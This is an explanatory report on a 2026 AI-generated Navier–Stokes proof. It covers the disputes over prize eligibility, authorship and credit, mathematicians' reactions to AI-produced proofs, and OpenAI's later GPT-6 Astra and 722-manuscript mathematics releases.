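The objection to a forced answer is that it doesn't settle what many specialists wanted to know, which is whether a fluid left to itself can break down. For that reason most experts, as Scientific American noted, usually write the problem without a force. OpenAI's proof starts with a flow that blows up and then adds whatever force that flow needs. Fefferman's remark about walls suggests a further argument, that a singularity in a forced fluid may be partly due to the force, just as one next to a wall may be partly due to the wall. The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* also judged that the published material "narrows the claim", and quoted the reference to statements C and D.

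The comparison with a wall is weaker than it looks, though, because a wall stays beside the singularity, while OpenAI's force and all its derivatives fade away there. Still, Constantin and colleagues showed that the force cannot switch off completely near the blow-up, so this particular flow depends on it to the end.

Fefferman also seems to have included the force deliberately. He allowed it only in C and D, under strict conditions, and the later erratum that corrected the periodic version did not remove it. He told Quanta Magazine that he was thrilled "that the problem was solved", and the magazine reports no reservation from him about the force.

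The day before OpenAI's announcement, Tao wrote that blow-up with a force was widely expected to be possible, so the result was less surprising than unforced blow-up would have been. But no one had come close to constructing such a flow with full viscosity, and Córdoba, who had worked on forced blow-up for years, told Scientific American that he and Martínez-Zoroa were "a little bit in shock".

OpenAI answered the institute's question by proving blow-up with an external force, which is easier than proving it without one. Whether an unforced fluid can blow up was still open when OpenAI published.

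### Who could receive the money

Alpöge and Buckmaster's unforced proof in November makes this argument much less important. An unforced blow-up in all of space from an admissible starting flow both proves C and refutes A. If their flow meets those conditions, the problem is solved even for someone who rejects the September answer. The institute then has to decide which proof to reward and whom to name.

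The Clay Mathematics Institute can give the prize to one person, divide it among several solvers or their heirs, or give no prize. Anyone is eligible except members of its boards and people with certain financial or managerial ties to it.

| Possible recipients | Main argument for | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | First proof of C and D | The rules refer to persons and heirs and do not mention companies |
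| Alpöge and Buckmaster | First proof without a force | Their proof came ten weeks after OpenAI's |
| Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa | They published the strategy of building a blow-up with a force | They did not solve the prize problem |

The prize rules do not define "person", and a company counts as one for many legal purposes. The rules also mention heirs, which suggests that the institute's board had human beings in mind. An AI model is not a legal person, so it could not receive the money whether or not the word includes companies.

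If the institute credits whoever first had a correct solution, the credit goes to OpenAI for its September proof. The November proof answers a different and arguably better question. But the first condition requires publication in a refereed outlet, and if OpenAI never submits its paper, Alpöge and Buckmaster could be the first to meet it. Lei and Ren, or anyone else with a clearer version of the September proof, could also be first, but the institute would then have to decide how much credit OpenAI deserved.

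General acceptance may also take longer for the November proof. Tao ranked that month's results by how well people had "digested" them, and put the unforced Navier–Stokes proof below the unforced Euler proof, which already had a human-readable version. Pagel (2026), in *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?*, already counted two Millennium problems for which solutions had been claimed that year, and described the pair's November proof as a claimed solution.

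The September dispute could also affect the prize, because the institute may award nothing if it cannot decide who deserves credit for a solution. It can reconsider when new information appears, but only after another two years. OpenAI's unpublished prompts and the agents' messages could prompt it to do so.

### Who signs a proof that an AI system found

OpenAI signed the Navier–Stokes paper as a company, without naming any of its staff. It had done the same in spring 2026 with a paper on Paul Erdős's problem of how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. Bubeck defended the practice to the computer scientist Lance Fortnow, who reported his reasoning in *Authorship in the AI Age* (Computational Complexity, 2026). Bubeck argued that the proof was an achievement of all of OpenAI, so it would be wrong to single out the few people who typed the prompts and checked the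 output.

Fortnow agreed in that case and compared it to the paper that confirmed the Higgs boson, which has "ATLAS Collaboration" on the author line. The best argument for signing as a company is that building and training the model took far more people than running it, and that a company, unlike a model, can answer for the work and hold the copyright. But the Higgs paper also lists nearly three thousand individuals at the end, and Fortnow thought OpenAI should do the same and name a contact if it published in a journal. The Navier–Stokes paper lists only the company, so a reader who wants to know why it omits the Madrid papers has no particular person to ask. One of Fortnow's commenters thought the practice was marketing ahead of a stock-market listing.

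Fortnow thinks company authorship makes sense only while a model is internal. Once the public can use the model, it is a tool, and researchers who solve a problem with it should disclose its role but not list its maker as an author. By this rule, OpenAI has no claim to authorship of Alpöge and Buckmaster's papers, although the two used Codex heavily. Anthropic might have one if its unreleased models contributed, as Bubeck says they did for the Euler proof. Buckmaster's description of the work as a purely personal collaboration is hard to reconcile with Bubeck's account, so applying the rule would require knowing which models the two had used.

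Anthropic has put its model's name on papers. When the company announced its own disproof of the same Erdős conjecture, a reader of Computational Complexity remarked that "Claude" was now an author. The case for doing so is that the author line then accurately names whatever produced the argument. A thought experiment in Fortnow's post supports this, although he did not offer it for that purpose. In it, you write a paper with a student by email, sharing the work equally, and then discover that the student had mostly been passing your messages to ChatGPT and returning the replies. Fortnow wrote that the student should come off the author list, but that it would feel strange to publish as the sole author. It would feel strange because you would be claiming work you did not do.

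Most publishers would still refuse a paper that listed Claude as an author. They follow the Committee on Publication Ethics, which holds that an AI tool can't be an author because it cannot take responsibility for the work, declare conflicts of interest or manage copyright. *What does generative AI mean for science?*, by Middleton, Shaw and Gauntlett, describes how four physicists got around this in February 2026 by listing Kevin Weil, a manager at OpenAI, as a co-author "on behalf of" ChatGPT 5.2. This provides a person who can sign the forms, but readers can learn little from his name about who did the physics.

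Three months before the Navier–Stokes announcement, the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (Alper, Barany and colleagues, 2026) argued that credit and responsibility "should not be given to automated systems". A working group of 16 wrote the text, which grew out of a conference at Leiden University in September 2025. The International Mathematical Union endorsed it, and more than 2,600 people have signed it.

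The declaration's best argument links credit to responsibility. Human authors are responsible for the completeness of a result's citations as well as its correctness, and they should actively look for the sources that made the result possible. Lean can remove most of the worry about correctness, but it can't check whether the citations are complete. If OpenAI had followed the declaration, particular people would have been responsible for a reference list that leaves out Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa.

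Choosing those people would have been awkward. Bubeck says the team had no research-level expertise in fluid dynamics. Its members chose the problems and moved the agents around, which is real work, but crediting them with a 165-page argument about a collapsing vortex would misrepresent who thought of it. The declaration says that AI may "obscure" the human labour behind a result without replacing it. That claim is easier to accept about the decades of mathematics the agents drew on than about the 88 hours they took to find the proof.

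Bachman notes in *The Leiden Declaration* that mathematicians cite the results they use directly but don't usually cite the work behind them. As AI systems produce more of the proofs, Bachman argues, people's contributions will move further back in the chain, where nobody cites them, and nothing in the recommendations would prevent this. OpenAI's own papers may already show the problem. The Euler paper cites the Madrid mathematicians, but the Navier–Stokes paper does not, though the agents working on it had the Euler proof to start from.

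These questions were already becoming routine before OpenAI's announcement. Abrishami's *In August, 25% of math preprints acknowledged AI use* found that the share of mathematics preprints acknowledging AI had risen from 4 per cent in April 2026 to 25 per cent in August. In August, 6 per cent credited AI with a substantial contribution to the research.

Etingof and Gerovitch (2026), in *Mathematics of the Future*, want mathematicians to give up an "ownership culture" built on priority and publication records, and to value understanding, judgement and communication more highly. If careers depended less on author lists, it would matter less who signed a paper, though a $1 million prize or a medal would still need a recipient.

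### The case for Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa

Buckmaster has made the strongest claim on behalf of the two Spanish mathematicians. In the statement accompanying his and Alpöge's papers, which Quanta Magazine quotes, he wrote that "Luis Martínez-Zoroa deserves a Fields Medal". The medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, is for people under 40, which is presumably why he did not name Córdoba as well. The International Mathematical Union awarded the 2026 medals in July, so the next are due in 2030.

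Buckmaster had spent a year extending the method, so he was in a good position to judge, and he was giving away credit he might have kept. Before OpenAI announced anything, Tao (2026) had also judged the method important, calling it one of the major promising approaches to blow-up in fluid equations. He compared it to convex integration, an established way of building solutions from finer and finer waves, but said that in this method the fine waves barely disturb the coarse ones.

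The pair also went against the trend toward computer-assisted proofs. Quanta Magazine reports that Córdoba likes to joke, "I don't use AI: I have Luis." Their method made blow-up with a force a serious line of research, and extending it to smooth forces took far more computation than they had used. If juries reward only the last step, prizes will increasingly go to whoever can afford the most computation.

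For the Clay prize, their claim must meet a stricter test. The Clay Mathematics Institute pays "special attention" to whether a solution "depends crucially" on insights published earlier. If it does, the institute can name the earlier work in the prize citation or recommend a share of the award for its author.

OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof only partly meets this test. It shares their general strategy for obtaining a smooth force, but its single contracting vortex has no counterpart in their layers, and a committee could reasonably conclude that the vortex was the crucial insight. Scientific American credits them with the approach the AI used, which it calls "forcing". That description fits the general strategy better than the mechanism.

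The Madrid mathematicians would have a stronger claim to a share if the prize went to Alpöge and Buckmaster and the November proof turned out to depend on the layers. Alpöge and Buckmaster would be unlikely to object, since they have already said that the primary intellectual credit for their September strategy belongs to the Madrid group. Martínez-Zoroa told Quanta Magazine that it "would have been nice to do this ourselves" and that he was very happy for Buckmaster.

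## What mathematicians said the proof means for their work

On 3 September, five days before OpenAI's announcement, Terence Tao used the Navier–Stokes problem, which he described as still open, as an example of how AI could answer a famous question and leave the field worse off. Over the following weeks, many mathematicians wrote about the same worry. They disagreed mainly about what they had wanted from such problems besides the answers.

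### Tao's warning

Tao argued in a thread of six posts that most of the problem's value had to come from what people learned while working on it, since the answer would hardly change how engineers and forecasters use the equations. He thought that until recently that learning had been going well, and AI tools had looked likely to help both solve the problem and prepare the next round of progress.

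In the approach discussed in the thread, which Tao calls "mainstream", mathematicians look for a candidate blow-up by computer and then try to prove that it is real. Even unfinished work of this kind can be useful, because others can refine the candidate or reuse an estimate for another equation. Tao feared that a mostly AI-generated solution would appear first, in a way that "contaminates the problem as a source of further advances". Once the answer is known, a young mathematician has less reason to spend years on partial results, even if those results would have produced the best ideas.

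This fear came only partly true. OpenAI's proof came mostly from AI, and it bypassed the search for a stable profile. But it settled only the versions of the problem with a force, so the question of blow-up without a force stayed open for another ten weeks. Lei and Ren have since simplified the September argument.

About three hours after OpenAI posted its result, Tao explained how good problems could run out even though the supply of problems is infinite. He compared this to a country surrounded by ocean running short of drinking water. Most possible questions, he said, are too easy or too hard for known methods, or would teach nobody anything if answered, such as the value of some extremely distant digit of pi.

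It helps mathematicians to know roughly which problems are just out of reach. Each of the Madrid papers on forced blow-up, for example, had a visible defect, such as a force with only one derivative, that suggested what to try next. According to Tao, AI tools have "flattened the difficulty landscape" in many areas, leaving no clear boundary between what they can and cannot solve. He blamed this partly on the speed of change and partly on AI companies, which do not disclose their failures or how they reached their solutions. Mathematicians would learn a good deal about what is still hard from an account of where OpenAI's agents got stuck on the other Millennium problems.

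Tao also worried that researchers might stop telling one another what they are working on, which he thinks would do "serious long-term damage to the future of the field". They have a reason to stop, because even a rumour that somebody is working on a promising problem can now set off a huge AI effort to solve it first, as one did at OpenAI.

### From scarce proofs to abundant ones

Tao (2026) gave a more general explanation in October, in the lecture slides *Math 2.0*. When proofs were scarce, a solved problem was good evidence of new understanding, because people could rarely solve a hard problem without a new idea. But proofs suit machine learning unusually well, because a computer can check them, they need no experiments, and there are many good examples to train on. Proofs are now becoming abundant, so the number of solved problems is much weaker evidence of how well anyone understands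 the subject.

Tao added that most problems at the frontier remained unsolved even after massive spending on computation, and that there will always be harder ones. This is consistent with the warning about scarcity, since an endless supply of problems is little help to people who cannot tell which ones are worth working on.

Tao had been one of the best-known supporters of AI in mathematics and had appeared in an OpenAI promotional video a few months earlier. Howlett reported in *25 winners of math’s ‘Nobel Prize’ decry the AI invasion* that Tao now called the video "that infamous advertisement". Tao thought companies were racing to build powerful autonomous systems "regardless of their actual value to society".

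In a Coda Story profile of Tao, the journalist calls the crisis "existential". According to New Scientist passages reprinted in Math Scholar's *Mathematicians address artificial intelligence*, Tao thinks mathematicians face a severe peril and should together reimagine what it means to be one. In a lecture at the International Congress of Mathematicians in Philadelphia in July, he had compared the situation with the foundational crisis of the early twentieth century, when paradoxes forced mathematicians to rethink the logical basis of their subject. The Cambridge mathematics magazine *Plus* found the lecture fairly encouraging. The comparison is hopeful because that crisis led to much of modern logic, including the ideas behind proof checkers such as Lean.

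### The Fields medallists' declaration

Three days after OpenAI's announcement, Tao (2026), in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, published a declaration by 25 Fields Medalists, including himself. The declaration followed a week of discussions, and Tao regretted that the group had no time to consult more widely, as the Leiden working group had. More than 7,200 people had signed it by 16 September, but signing was voluntary, so the number does not show what share of mathematicians agree.

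The medallists accept that language models can now solve major open problems in many fields and that AI could speed up genuine mathematical study, and they expect their profession to change. They do not ask companies to stop building such systems or applying them to mathematics.

The medallists object to companies using famous problems as benchmarks. They argue that solving one used to be a sure sign of new insight. Mathematicians then spent years discussing and simplifying the solution, until ideally a student could learn it from a textbook. A company that wants to demonstrate a model needs only the proof, and can then move on to the next problem. The medallists fear that the "mass production" of true-or-false verdicts could "destroy fertile ground". They also complain that rushed announcements leave no time to write the argument up properly, isolate the new methods or cite earlier work.

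They don't mention OpenAI or Navier–Stokes. The complaint about citations fits OpenAI's Navier–Stokes paper, and the complaint about bad writing fits Alpöge and Buckmaster's hurried Euler paper.

The medallists call on mathematicians, AI companies and society to address these issues urgently, but they offer few remedies, and propose neither a waiting period before announcements nor a rule about publishing prompts. M. Levent Doğan, a postdoctoral researcher at LMU in Munich, criticized this gap in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026). Doğan thought it obvious that corporations have different goals from mathematicians, and strange to blame machines for producing results efficiently when universities had spent decades rewarding people for the number of papers they produced. Doğan also thought that 25 Fields medallists had wasted a chance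 to push for different rewards. This is a strong criticism, because mathematicians could change how they hire and promote people without any company's agreement.

### The comparison with chess and Go

In the statement he released on 7 September, Buckmaster called the new situation a "Deep Blue-Kasparov moment", referring to the 1997 match in which an IBM computer beat the world chess champion. He had planned to say that his and Alpöge's theorems mattered less than the fact that a mathematician and a language model could now do such work in a month. He thought this would affect how mathematicians train students, assign credit and referee papers, and how they decide "what is worth one human life's attention".

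Buckmaster's own papers suggest how refereeing might change. Lean had already checked the Euler theorem, so a referee would have little reason to spend months looking for errors and could instead ask whether the paper explains the argument well. Buckmaster himself said the explanation was bad. Deciding which problems to work on is harder, because another group's agents might now take a few days to solve a problem that once justified a decade of somebody's career, and nobody can tell in advance which problems those are.

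People still play chess and Go even though computers beat them. On a panel for Quanta Magazine's *The Joy of Why*, Steven Strogatz wondered whether mathematics, too, might turn out to be "about the journey and not the destination". In *After Math*, De Toffoli and Duede (2026) partly agree, since nobody plays Twister mainly to win and one can play Go well and still lose. But they think this defence of mathematics concedes too much, because it accepts that mathematics is a game that AI has won. They reject two assumptions behind that claim, that AI really solved the problem and that solving problems is all mathematicians do.

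De Toffoli and Duede argue against the idea that AI solved the problem, because they hold that a real solution must be both a logical proof and an intelligible one. A logical proof is a chain of valid steps that a machine can check. An intelligible proof gives people ideas they can grasp, teach and use elsewhere. In the past, a logical proof was usually intelligible too, because nobody could produce an enormously complicated formal argument without first having the ideas behind it. That is no longer always so. Lean verified Alpöge and Buckmaster's first Euler proof before the two mathematicians understood it.

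An argument can also do harm if it is intelligible but lacks a complete proof. De Toffoli and Duede cite William Thurston's theorem on the geometry of certain three-dimensional spaces, a major insight whose proofs were not complete enough. The mathematicians Jaffe and Quinn warned that such work could become a "roadblock rather than an inspiration".

Four days after OpenAI's announcement, De Toffoli and Duede wrote that OpenAI had given an answer but not a solution. Their verdict could only be provisional, because it was too early to tell how much people could learn from the paper, and a proof can become intelligible as people work through it. By their standard, the people who later explain the argument help to solve the problem.

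They also point out that mathematicians' work includes inventing concepts, asking new questions, connecting distant subjects and teaching, though AI may come to do some of this as well. Jacob Tsimerman, who won a Fields Medal in 2026 and was temporarily leaving mathematics for an AI company, predicted in his medal lecture that AI would be superhuman at mathematics within a few years, including at making conjectures and insightful definitions. Plus reported him as saying that "some version of maths as it exists today will be lost" and that it was all right to grieve for it.

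### The case for more answers

Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician and AI researcher at Google DeepMind, predicted in Proofs and Prompts that the medallists' objections "will not age well". Mathematicians have always relied on theorems they have not fully digested. The proof of the classification of finite simple groups, for example, is so long that hardly anyone could absorb all of it, but people use the result anyway. On this view, a formally verified machine proof adds to what mathematicians can build on, and it would also be a discovery if famous problems turned out to be easy for a machine with enough computing power. Interpreting a machine proof may take many people, but Nguyen thinks this could be healthy because it would force them to decide what is worth understanding.

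Nguyen compares this with finding longitude at sea, which once attracted great intellectual effort and large rewards. Satellites now do it for everyone, and nobody misses the old difficulty. The comparison is less convincing for Navier–Stokes, because a navigator needed only the ship's position, while mathematicians had little use for a yes or no about blow-up alone and hoped to gain new methods.

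Nguyen also calls understanding "in some sense, a luxury". *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics* (Cohn, 2026), published three days earlier, argues by contrast that understanding and usefulness are inseparable. People who lack crucial understanding cannot work out which question they need answered. Someone who asked in September only whether the Navier–Stokes equations can break down would have heard that they can, but might not have known to ask whether the fluid needs a specially designed force.

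Other optimists think AI will probably supply ideas as well as answers. In *We're gonna need a lot more mathematicians*, the computer scientist Sahai (2026) wrote that the systems he had used were "already producing beautiful new ideas" and doing much more than fast calculation. OpenAI's proof gives this some support, since Lei and Ren kept two of its main ideas when they simplified the rest. If AI does produce new ideas, people will have more mathematics to absorb, which would help to explain Sahai's title.

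In *The Future of Mathematics*, Avigad (2026) finds the tone of mathematicians' responses generally positive and warns against too narrow a view of what mathematicians do. He opens with the philosopher Howard Stein's remark that mathematics had a "second birth" in the nineteenth century. The subject survived that transformation, although mathematicians, rather than AI, carried it out.

Timothy Gowers, who won a Fields Medal in 1998, agrees that there is a crisis but did not sign the declaration. In *Why I didn’t sign the Fields medallists’ letter*, Gowers (2026) objects to the declaration's claim that solving problems is only a tool for reaching understanding. He says some mathematicians see it that way, but others mainly want to solve problems and value understanding because it helps them do so. He does not fully share the medallists' view himself, but does not want to call anyone's temperament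 wrong. He also discloses that OpenAI has given him early and free access to its models but has never paid him.

This difference in temperament affects what mathematicians stand to lose. Someone who mainly wants to understand can study a proof that an AI system found, but someone who loves solving problems will find little comfort in being told that understanding was always the real goal. Gowers has felt a different loss. His group in Cambridge was trying to automate mathematics by working out how people find proofs. Language models now prove theorems without that knowledge, which removes one of the group's main motivations.

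### Whether solved problems can still teach

Gowers tells a story from childhood that bears on Tao's fear. At about 11 he tried to prove Fermat's Last Theorem, starting with cubes. He wrote out the differences between successive cubes and looked for a reason why none of them was itself a cube:

- Cubes: 1, 8, 27, 64, 125
- Differences: 7, 19, 37, 61
- Differences of those: 12, 18, 24
- Differences again: 6, 6

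He noticed that repeated differences of nth powers always end in the constant n!, which for cubes is 3 × 2 × 1 = 6. This helped him greatly when he later studied the topic at school, though it did not prove the theorem.

Gowers tells the story to support the medallists' point that people learn from problems they fail to solve. It also shows that people can learn from a problem that has already been solved. Euler had proved the case of cubes more than 200 years earlier, but Gowers did not know this and had no answer in front of him. A published blow-up proof could still be good training for a student who tries to rebuild it, but professionals have less reason to spend years on the subject once the answer is known.

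People also find things they were not looking for. In *The Mathematicians are struggling*, the economist Gans (2026) compares the medallists' worry to the loss of library browsing, where readers often found something better beside the book they had come for. Online search took that experience away but gave searchers a great deal in return. The comparison therefore supports the claim that something will be lost, but it doesn't show that the loss will outweigh the gain.

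Results are harder to digest when they arrive quickly. Baker (2026) was preparing a post when news came of the Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, and was preparing another when the Navier–Stokes result arrived. Baker instead wrote down some quick thoughts before bed, in *Some late-night thoughts on AI and the future of research in mathematics*. If people cannot finish an essay about one result before the next appears, they will struggle to turn each one into a textbook chapter.

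### Whether young mathematicians can still train

Gireeja Ranade, who teaches at Berkeley, describes two students' reactions in *AI, Mathematics, Education, and a public goods problem* (2026). One came to office hours the day after the announcement to talk about the result and said, "I really need some therapy." The other no longer felt like "putting in any effort at all" because the models could do everything. Ranade's own generation could not look answers up quickly, so they struggled with problems together and came to love the work. The students' reactions are only anecdotes, but they show how training could suffer even if AI never takes a mathematician's job. Ranade worries about whether the jobs will exist and whether enough students will want to prepare for them.

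Sahai remembers fellow students who could understand new ideas, but more slowly than the best in the class. Nearly all of them gave up on research. Sahai writes that professional mathematicians are about to learn how those students felt. On the Quanta Magazine panel, Ravi Vakil regretted that people leave mathematics because they did badly in a competition. If speed matters less once machines are faster than everyone, some of the people who would have left might stay, but departments would still have to value slow, careful understanding when they hire.

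In October, Buckmaster (2026) predicted in *Mathematics is a subject for the young* that today's graduate students and postdocs will decide what the subject becomes, which he thinks will give a new sense to the common saying that mathematicians do their best work young. He thinks senior mathematicians have a duty to protect younger mathematicians' ideas and recognize their contributions. Buckmaster himself could answer OpenAI in public in September because he was a professor with a finished Lean proof, whereas a graduate student with half an idea would have had little to show.

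### Who chooses the problems

In September, OpenAI picked its targets from a list that mathematicians had drawn up in 2000 to direct attention to deep questions. A company can also use the list to see which results will make headlines. "These questions are lighthouses," Tao said of the Millennium problems in an interview that Smithsonian Magazine quotes. Mathematicians can keep publishing such lists and accept that companies will rush to solve the problems, or they can keep their best questions private, which is the secrecy Tao fears.

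Some mathematicians have tried to influence the companies. In September, nine mathematicians and physicists, including Gowers and the signatory Martin Hairer, formed an independent advisory group at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton. It began by advising OpenAI on how to coordinate the release of results from an internal model. Its advice addresses the medallists' complaint about rushed announcements, but OpenAI still chooses the problems.

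The Association for Human Mathematics, which a group of mathematicians had been preparing before the announcement and launched that week, is more critical. Naomi Sweeting of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology told Howlett that the current relationship between mathematics and AI companies is "both harmful and short-sighted". Forty-two mathematicians who are Fellows of the Royal Society raised a broader concern, writing to its president on 16 September to warn about the speed of AI development and the possible risk to humanity. In *Open letter from Fellows of the Royal Society on AI existential risk*, Green (2026) argued that mathematicians can see this speed for themselves without relying on the companies' claims.

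Anthropic and OpenAI both sponsored a more modest experiment, a 40-hour contest planned at Caltech for the end of October. According to Torres, teams would have to publish their whole process, including failed attempts, and defend their findings before judges who would assess understanding as well as correctness.

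## GPT-6 Astra, claims of AGI and OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

OpenAI released the Navier–Stokes proof between two other sets of AI-generated mathematics, ten results in August 2026 and 372 in October. The proof was a single result from a search that cost millions of dollars, so it might have been luck. The October results are a good test of that because they came from the same internal model and most took far less computing.

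### GPT-6 Astra and the August results

On 1 August OpenAI published *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, a set of results by an early version of GPT-6 Astra. They included the first non-sofic group, which later led to Thom's complaint. They also included tighter limits on how densely spheres can pack in high dimensions, and a proof that a lattice problem related to quantum-resistant cryptography is hard to solve even approximately. The tokens needed to find all ten solutions would have cost about $2,000 at the prices of Sol, another OpenAI model. OpenAI staff wrote up the arguments with Astra's help, and Astra then formalized each one in Lean. OpenAI called the ten "a selection" and did not say how many problems Astra had failed to solve, so outsiders could not calculate its success rate.

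OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, at first only for customers in its Daybreak programme, according to Constellation Research's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* (2026). The Navier–Stokes agents were in the middle of their search at the time, so OpenAI was already using a stronger model than the one it was launching.

It is hard to say how much stronger the internal model is than Astra. OpenAI's launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives Astra a score of 98 per cent on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a test of very difficult problems with known answers. A score that high leaves too little room for the test to show how much better a stronger model is. OpenAI described the internal model as a "step-function improvement on many benchmarks", but published no scores for it alongside the Navier–Stokes proof. The problems it solved are better evidence. OpenAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial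 Intelligence* reports that the model had resolved more than 100 long-standing problems by 21 September, at a pace that surprised the company's own mathematicians.

### Claims that AGI had arrived

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that can match or surpass people at almost any intellectual task. OpenAI did not officially call Astra AGI, but its president, Greg Brockman, said at the launch that he personally thought "we're there" (Android Authority, *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra*, 2026). AI2SQL's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra*, a post on a software company's blog, adds that Brockman spoke of an "AGI era". Asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, he replied that the term no longer triggered anything in a contract and described it as a mission or a spiritual concept, which provides no way to test whether Astra qualifies.

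Brockman cannot have relied on the Navier–Stokes proof, because the agents found it two days later. OpenAI didn't claim AGI when it announced the proof, and mentioned AGI only when restating its mission. Melissa Lee, in Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), suggested that research-level mathematics makes it easier to believe AGI is close, and that this belief could help OpenAI before its planned stock-market listing. The company reportedly hopes for a valuation of up to $1.4 trillion. Lee is guessing at a motive, but the guess is a good reason to judge the theorems separately from the talk of AGI.

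The main objection to drawing general conclusions from the theorems predates the Navier–Stokes proof. *OpenAI's New Astra Model Made 10 Math Advances* (Harvey, 2026) reported the view of Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of AI companies, that success in checkable mathematics does not prove a universal ability to reason about science. A biologist deciding which experiment is worth a year's work has no equivalent of the proof checker Lean for ruling out bad ideas.

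In *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, Zvi Mowshowitz thought the August results pointed to a jump in scientific reasoning, probably a general one, but said nobody outside OpenAI knew how far Astra surpassed earlier models in mathematics. Alpöge said, as Harvey also reports, that Anthropic's publicly available Claude Fable had reproduced about half of the ten results within a day. This suggests that the ability was not unique to OpenAI, although finding a proof is easier once you know that one exists.

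Astra did improve outside mathematics. On ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks, it scored 100 per cent, against 78.5 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. On a similar test, ExploitGym, the score rose from 30.3 to 42.4 per cent, according to OpenAI. But a computer can check whether an attack works, much as Lean can check a proof, so these scores do not refute Marcus's argument. A better test would be work that cannot be checked automatically, such as explaining a proof so that other people can follow it. The October manuscripts provide some evidence about that.

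### What OpenAI did about pace

In its Navier–Stokes announcement, OpenAI wrote that "the next period of AI progress" had begun. It said that building systems people can steer and hold accountable "may require more deliberate choices about the pace of progress". The statement contains no date, threshold or example of such a choice, so it would be hard to show that the company had broken it.

Over the next four weeks OpenAI kept the internal model private but continued to release others, including GPT-6 Sol and Luna on 22 September. On 6 October it said it was still working to release the internal model "responsibly". Holding back a model limits what outsiders can do with it, but need not slow progress inside the company. On 8 September the internal model was still in training and its performance was still improving.

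Ana Maria Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI maths release* that the independent advisory group at the Institute for Advanced Study issued guidelines on 29 September asking AI companies to stop testing hard mathematics problems on private models. The group feared a "two-tier system" in which the companies would get ahead of everyone else. It also asked them to publish the prompts, time and computing cost behind each result.

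A week later OpenAI released hundreds of results from a private model. One of the most important manuscripts is dated 30 September, the day after the guidelines, though OpenAI may have obtained the result earlier. The company said it had drawn on the group's advice for the release, and it published an average computing cost. But it disagreed with the group's central request, defending continued testing of its internal models on mathematics as a way to build better tools for scientists.

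### The October release

At 6 p.m. New York time on 6 October, OpenAI put 722 manuscripts on GitHub and announced them in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. It had given the model about 4,000 problems. OpenAI sorted the manuscripts into 372 families, each about one problem or a group of related ones. Almost every result came from a single prompt to a single agent, and the average result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) very roughly estimates the cost of that much computing at $100 to $1,000.

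| | August results | Navier–Stokes | October release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Early GPT-6 Astra | Internal model | Internal model |
| Problems tried | Not given | Six Millennium problems and a few others | About 4,000 |
| Problems with published results | 10 | Navier–Stokes and Euler | 372 |
| Agents per result | Not given | About 10,000 | Usually one |
| Cost | About $2,000 for all ten | Several million dollars | Roughly $100 to $1,000 each |
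| Lean proofs | All ten | Yes | About 42 per cent of manuscripts |

The manuscripts cover most broad areas of mathematics. Lance Fortnow's *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) lists 40 families in theoretical computer science and 37 in combinatorics, and a selection from logic, quantum computing and other fields. One manuscript proves the Unique Games Conjecture, which says that a certain kind of constraint puzzle is hard to solve even approximately. A companion paper concerns Max-Cut, the problem of splitting a network into two groups with as many links as possible between them. A well-known algorithm always gets within about 12 per cent of the best split, and the paper proves that guaranteeing anything better is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as a large class of problems with no known fast solution. Another family, closer to the September proof, concerns fluid flows that obey the Navier–Stokes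 equations under an outside force and can carry out any computation.

The most celebrated result concerns the zeros of the Riemann zeta function, which determine how regularly the prime numbers are spaced. The relevant zeros all lie in a strip where the real part is between 0 and 1, and the Riemann hypothesis is that they all lie on the centre line, at 1/2. Mathematicians had previously excluded zeros only from a narrowing sliver at the strip's edge. OpenAI's 199-page manuscript proves that no zero has a real part above 7/8. By symmetry, none has a real part below 1/8 either, so a quarter of the strip contains no zeros. Leech and colleagues quote the number theorist Frank Calegari as saying that nobody had imagined proving this without proving the full hypothesis.

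That result has a Lean proof, and somebody outside OpenAI has rerun the check. The formal statement is nine lines long and uses Mathlib's definition of the zeta function, so there is little room for a mistake in what it means. Most of the release has been checked less thoroughly. OpenAI had formalized the main results of 300 of the 719 manuscripts, according to Signal Desk's *'Pure insanity'* (2026), and warned that "some of the unformalized results could have issues". By 10 October nobody had confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems.

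### Errors and unreadable papers

The first serious error surfaced within a day. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) describes how a wrong sign invalidated the argument in one manuscript and a construction that two others used. OpenAI withdrew all three, leaving 719, and had repaired another 14 by 10 October. By then, 17 of the 722 manuscripts, or about 2.4 per cent, were known to be faulty. The true share is probably higher, because very few people had read any of them closely. Leech and colleagues note that repairs are normal in research at this level.

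Errors can spread because some of the manuscripts rely on others. In 1970 mathematicians learned that no algorithm can decide, for every polynomial equation, whether it has a solution in whole numbers. OpenAI's 62-page manuscript on the same question for fractions uses two other new results from the release that no one had confirmed. A human author would usually wait for experts to accept such results before building on them.

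Many of the papers are also very hard to read. Lee describes a senior colleague who looked up one of his favourite problems and found the solution unintelligible. The colleague said that if he had received it as a journal editor, "it would have gone straight into the bin". Lee also asked GPT-5.6 Sol about a high-profile result and got the reply that the paper was "a serious hallucination". That is much weaker evidence, since an older model may fail to follow a correct proof for the same reasons a person would.

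People helped write up the ten results in August. In October, OpenAI listed the zeta paper as an exception to its standard procedure, partly because a person had edited it for readability, so the model seems to have written most of the others without such help. The model could find hundreds of proofs but often could not explain them well, which supports Marcus's distinction between checkable and open-ended work. This doesn't prove that the weakness is permanent, or even that OpenAI had tried hard to train the model to explain its proofs.

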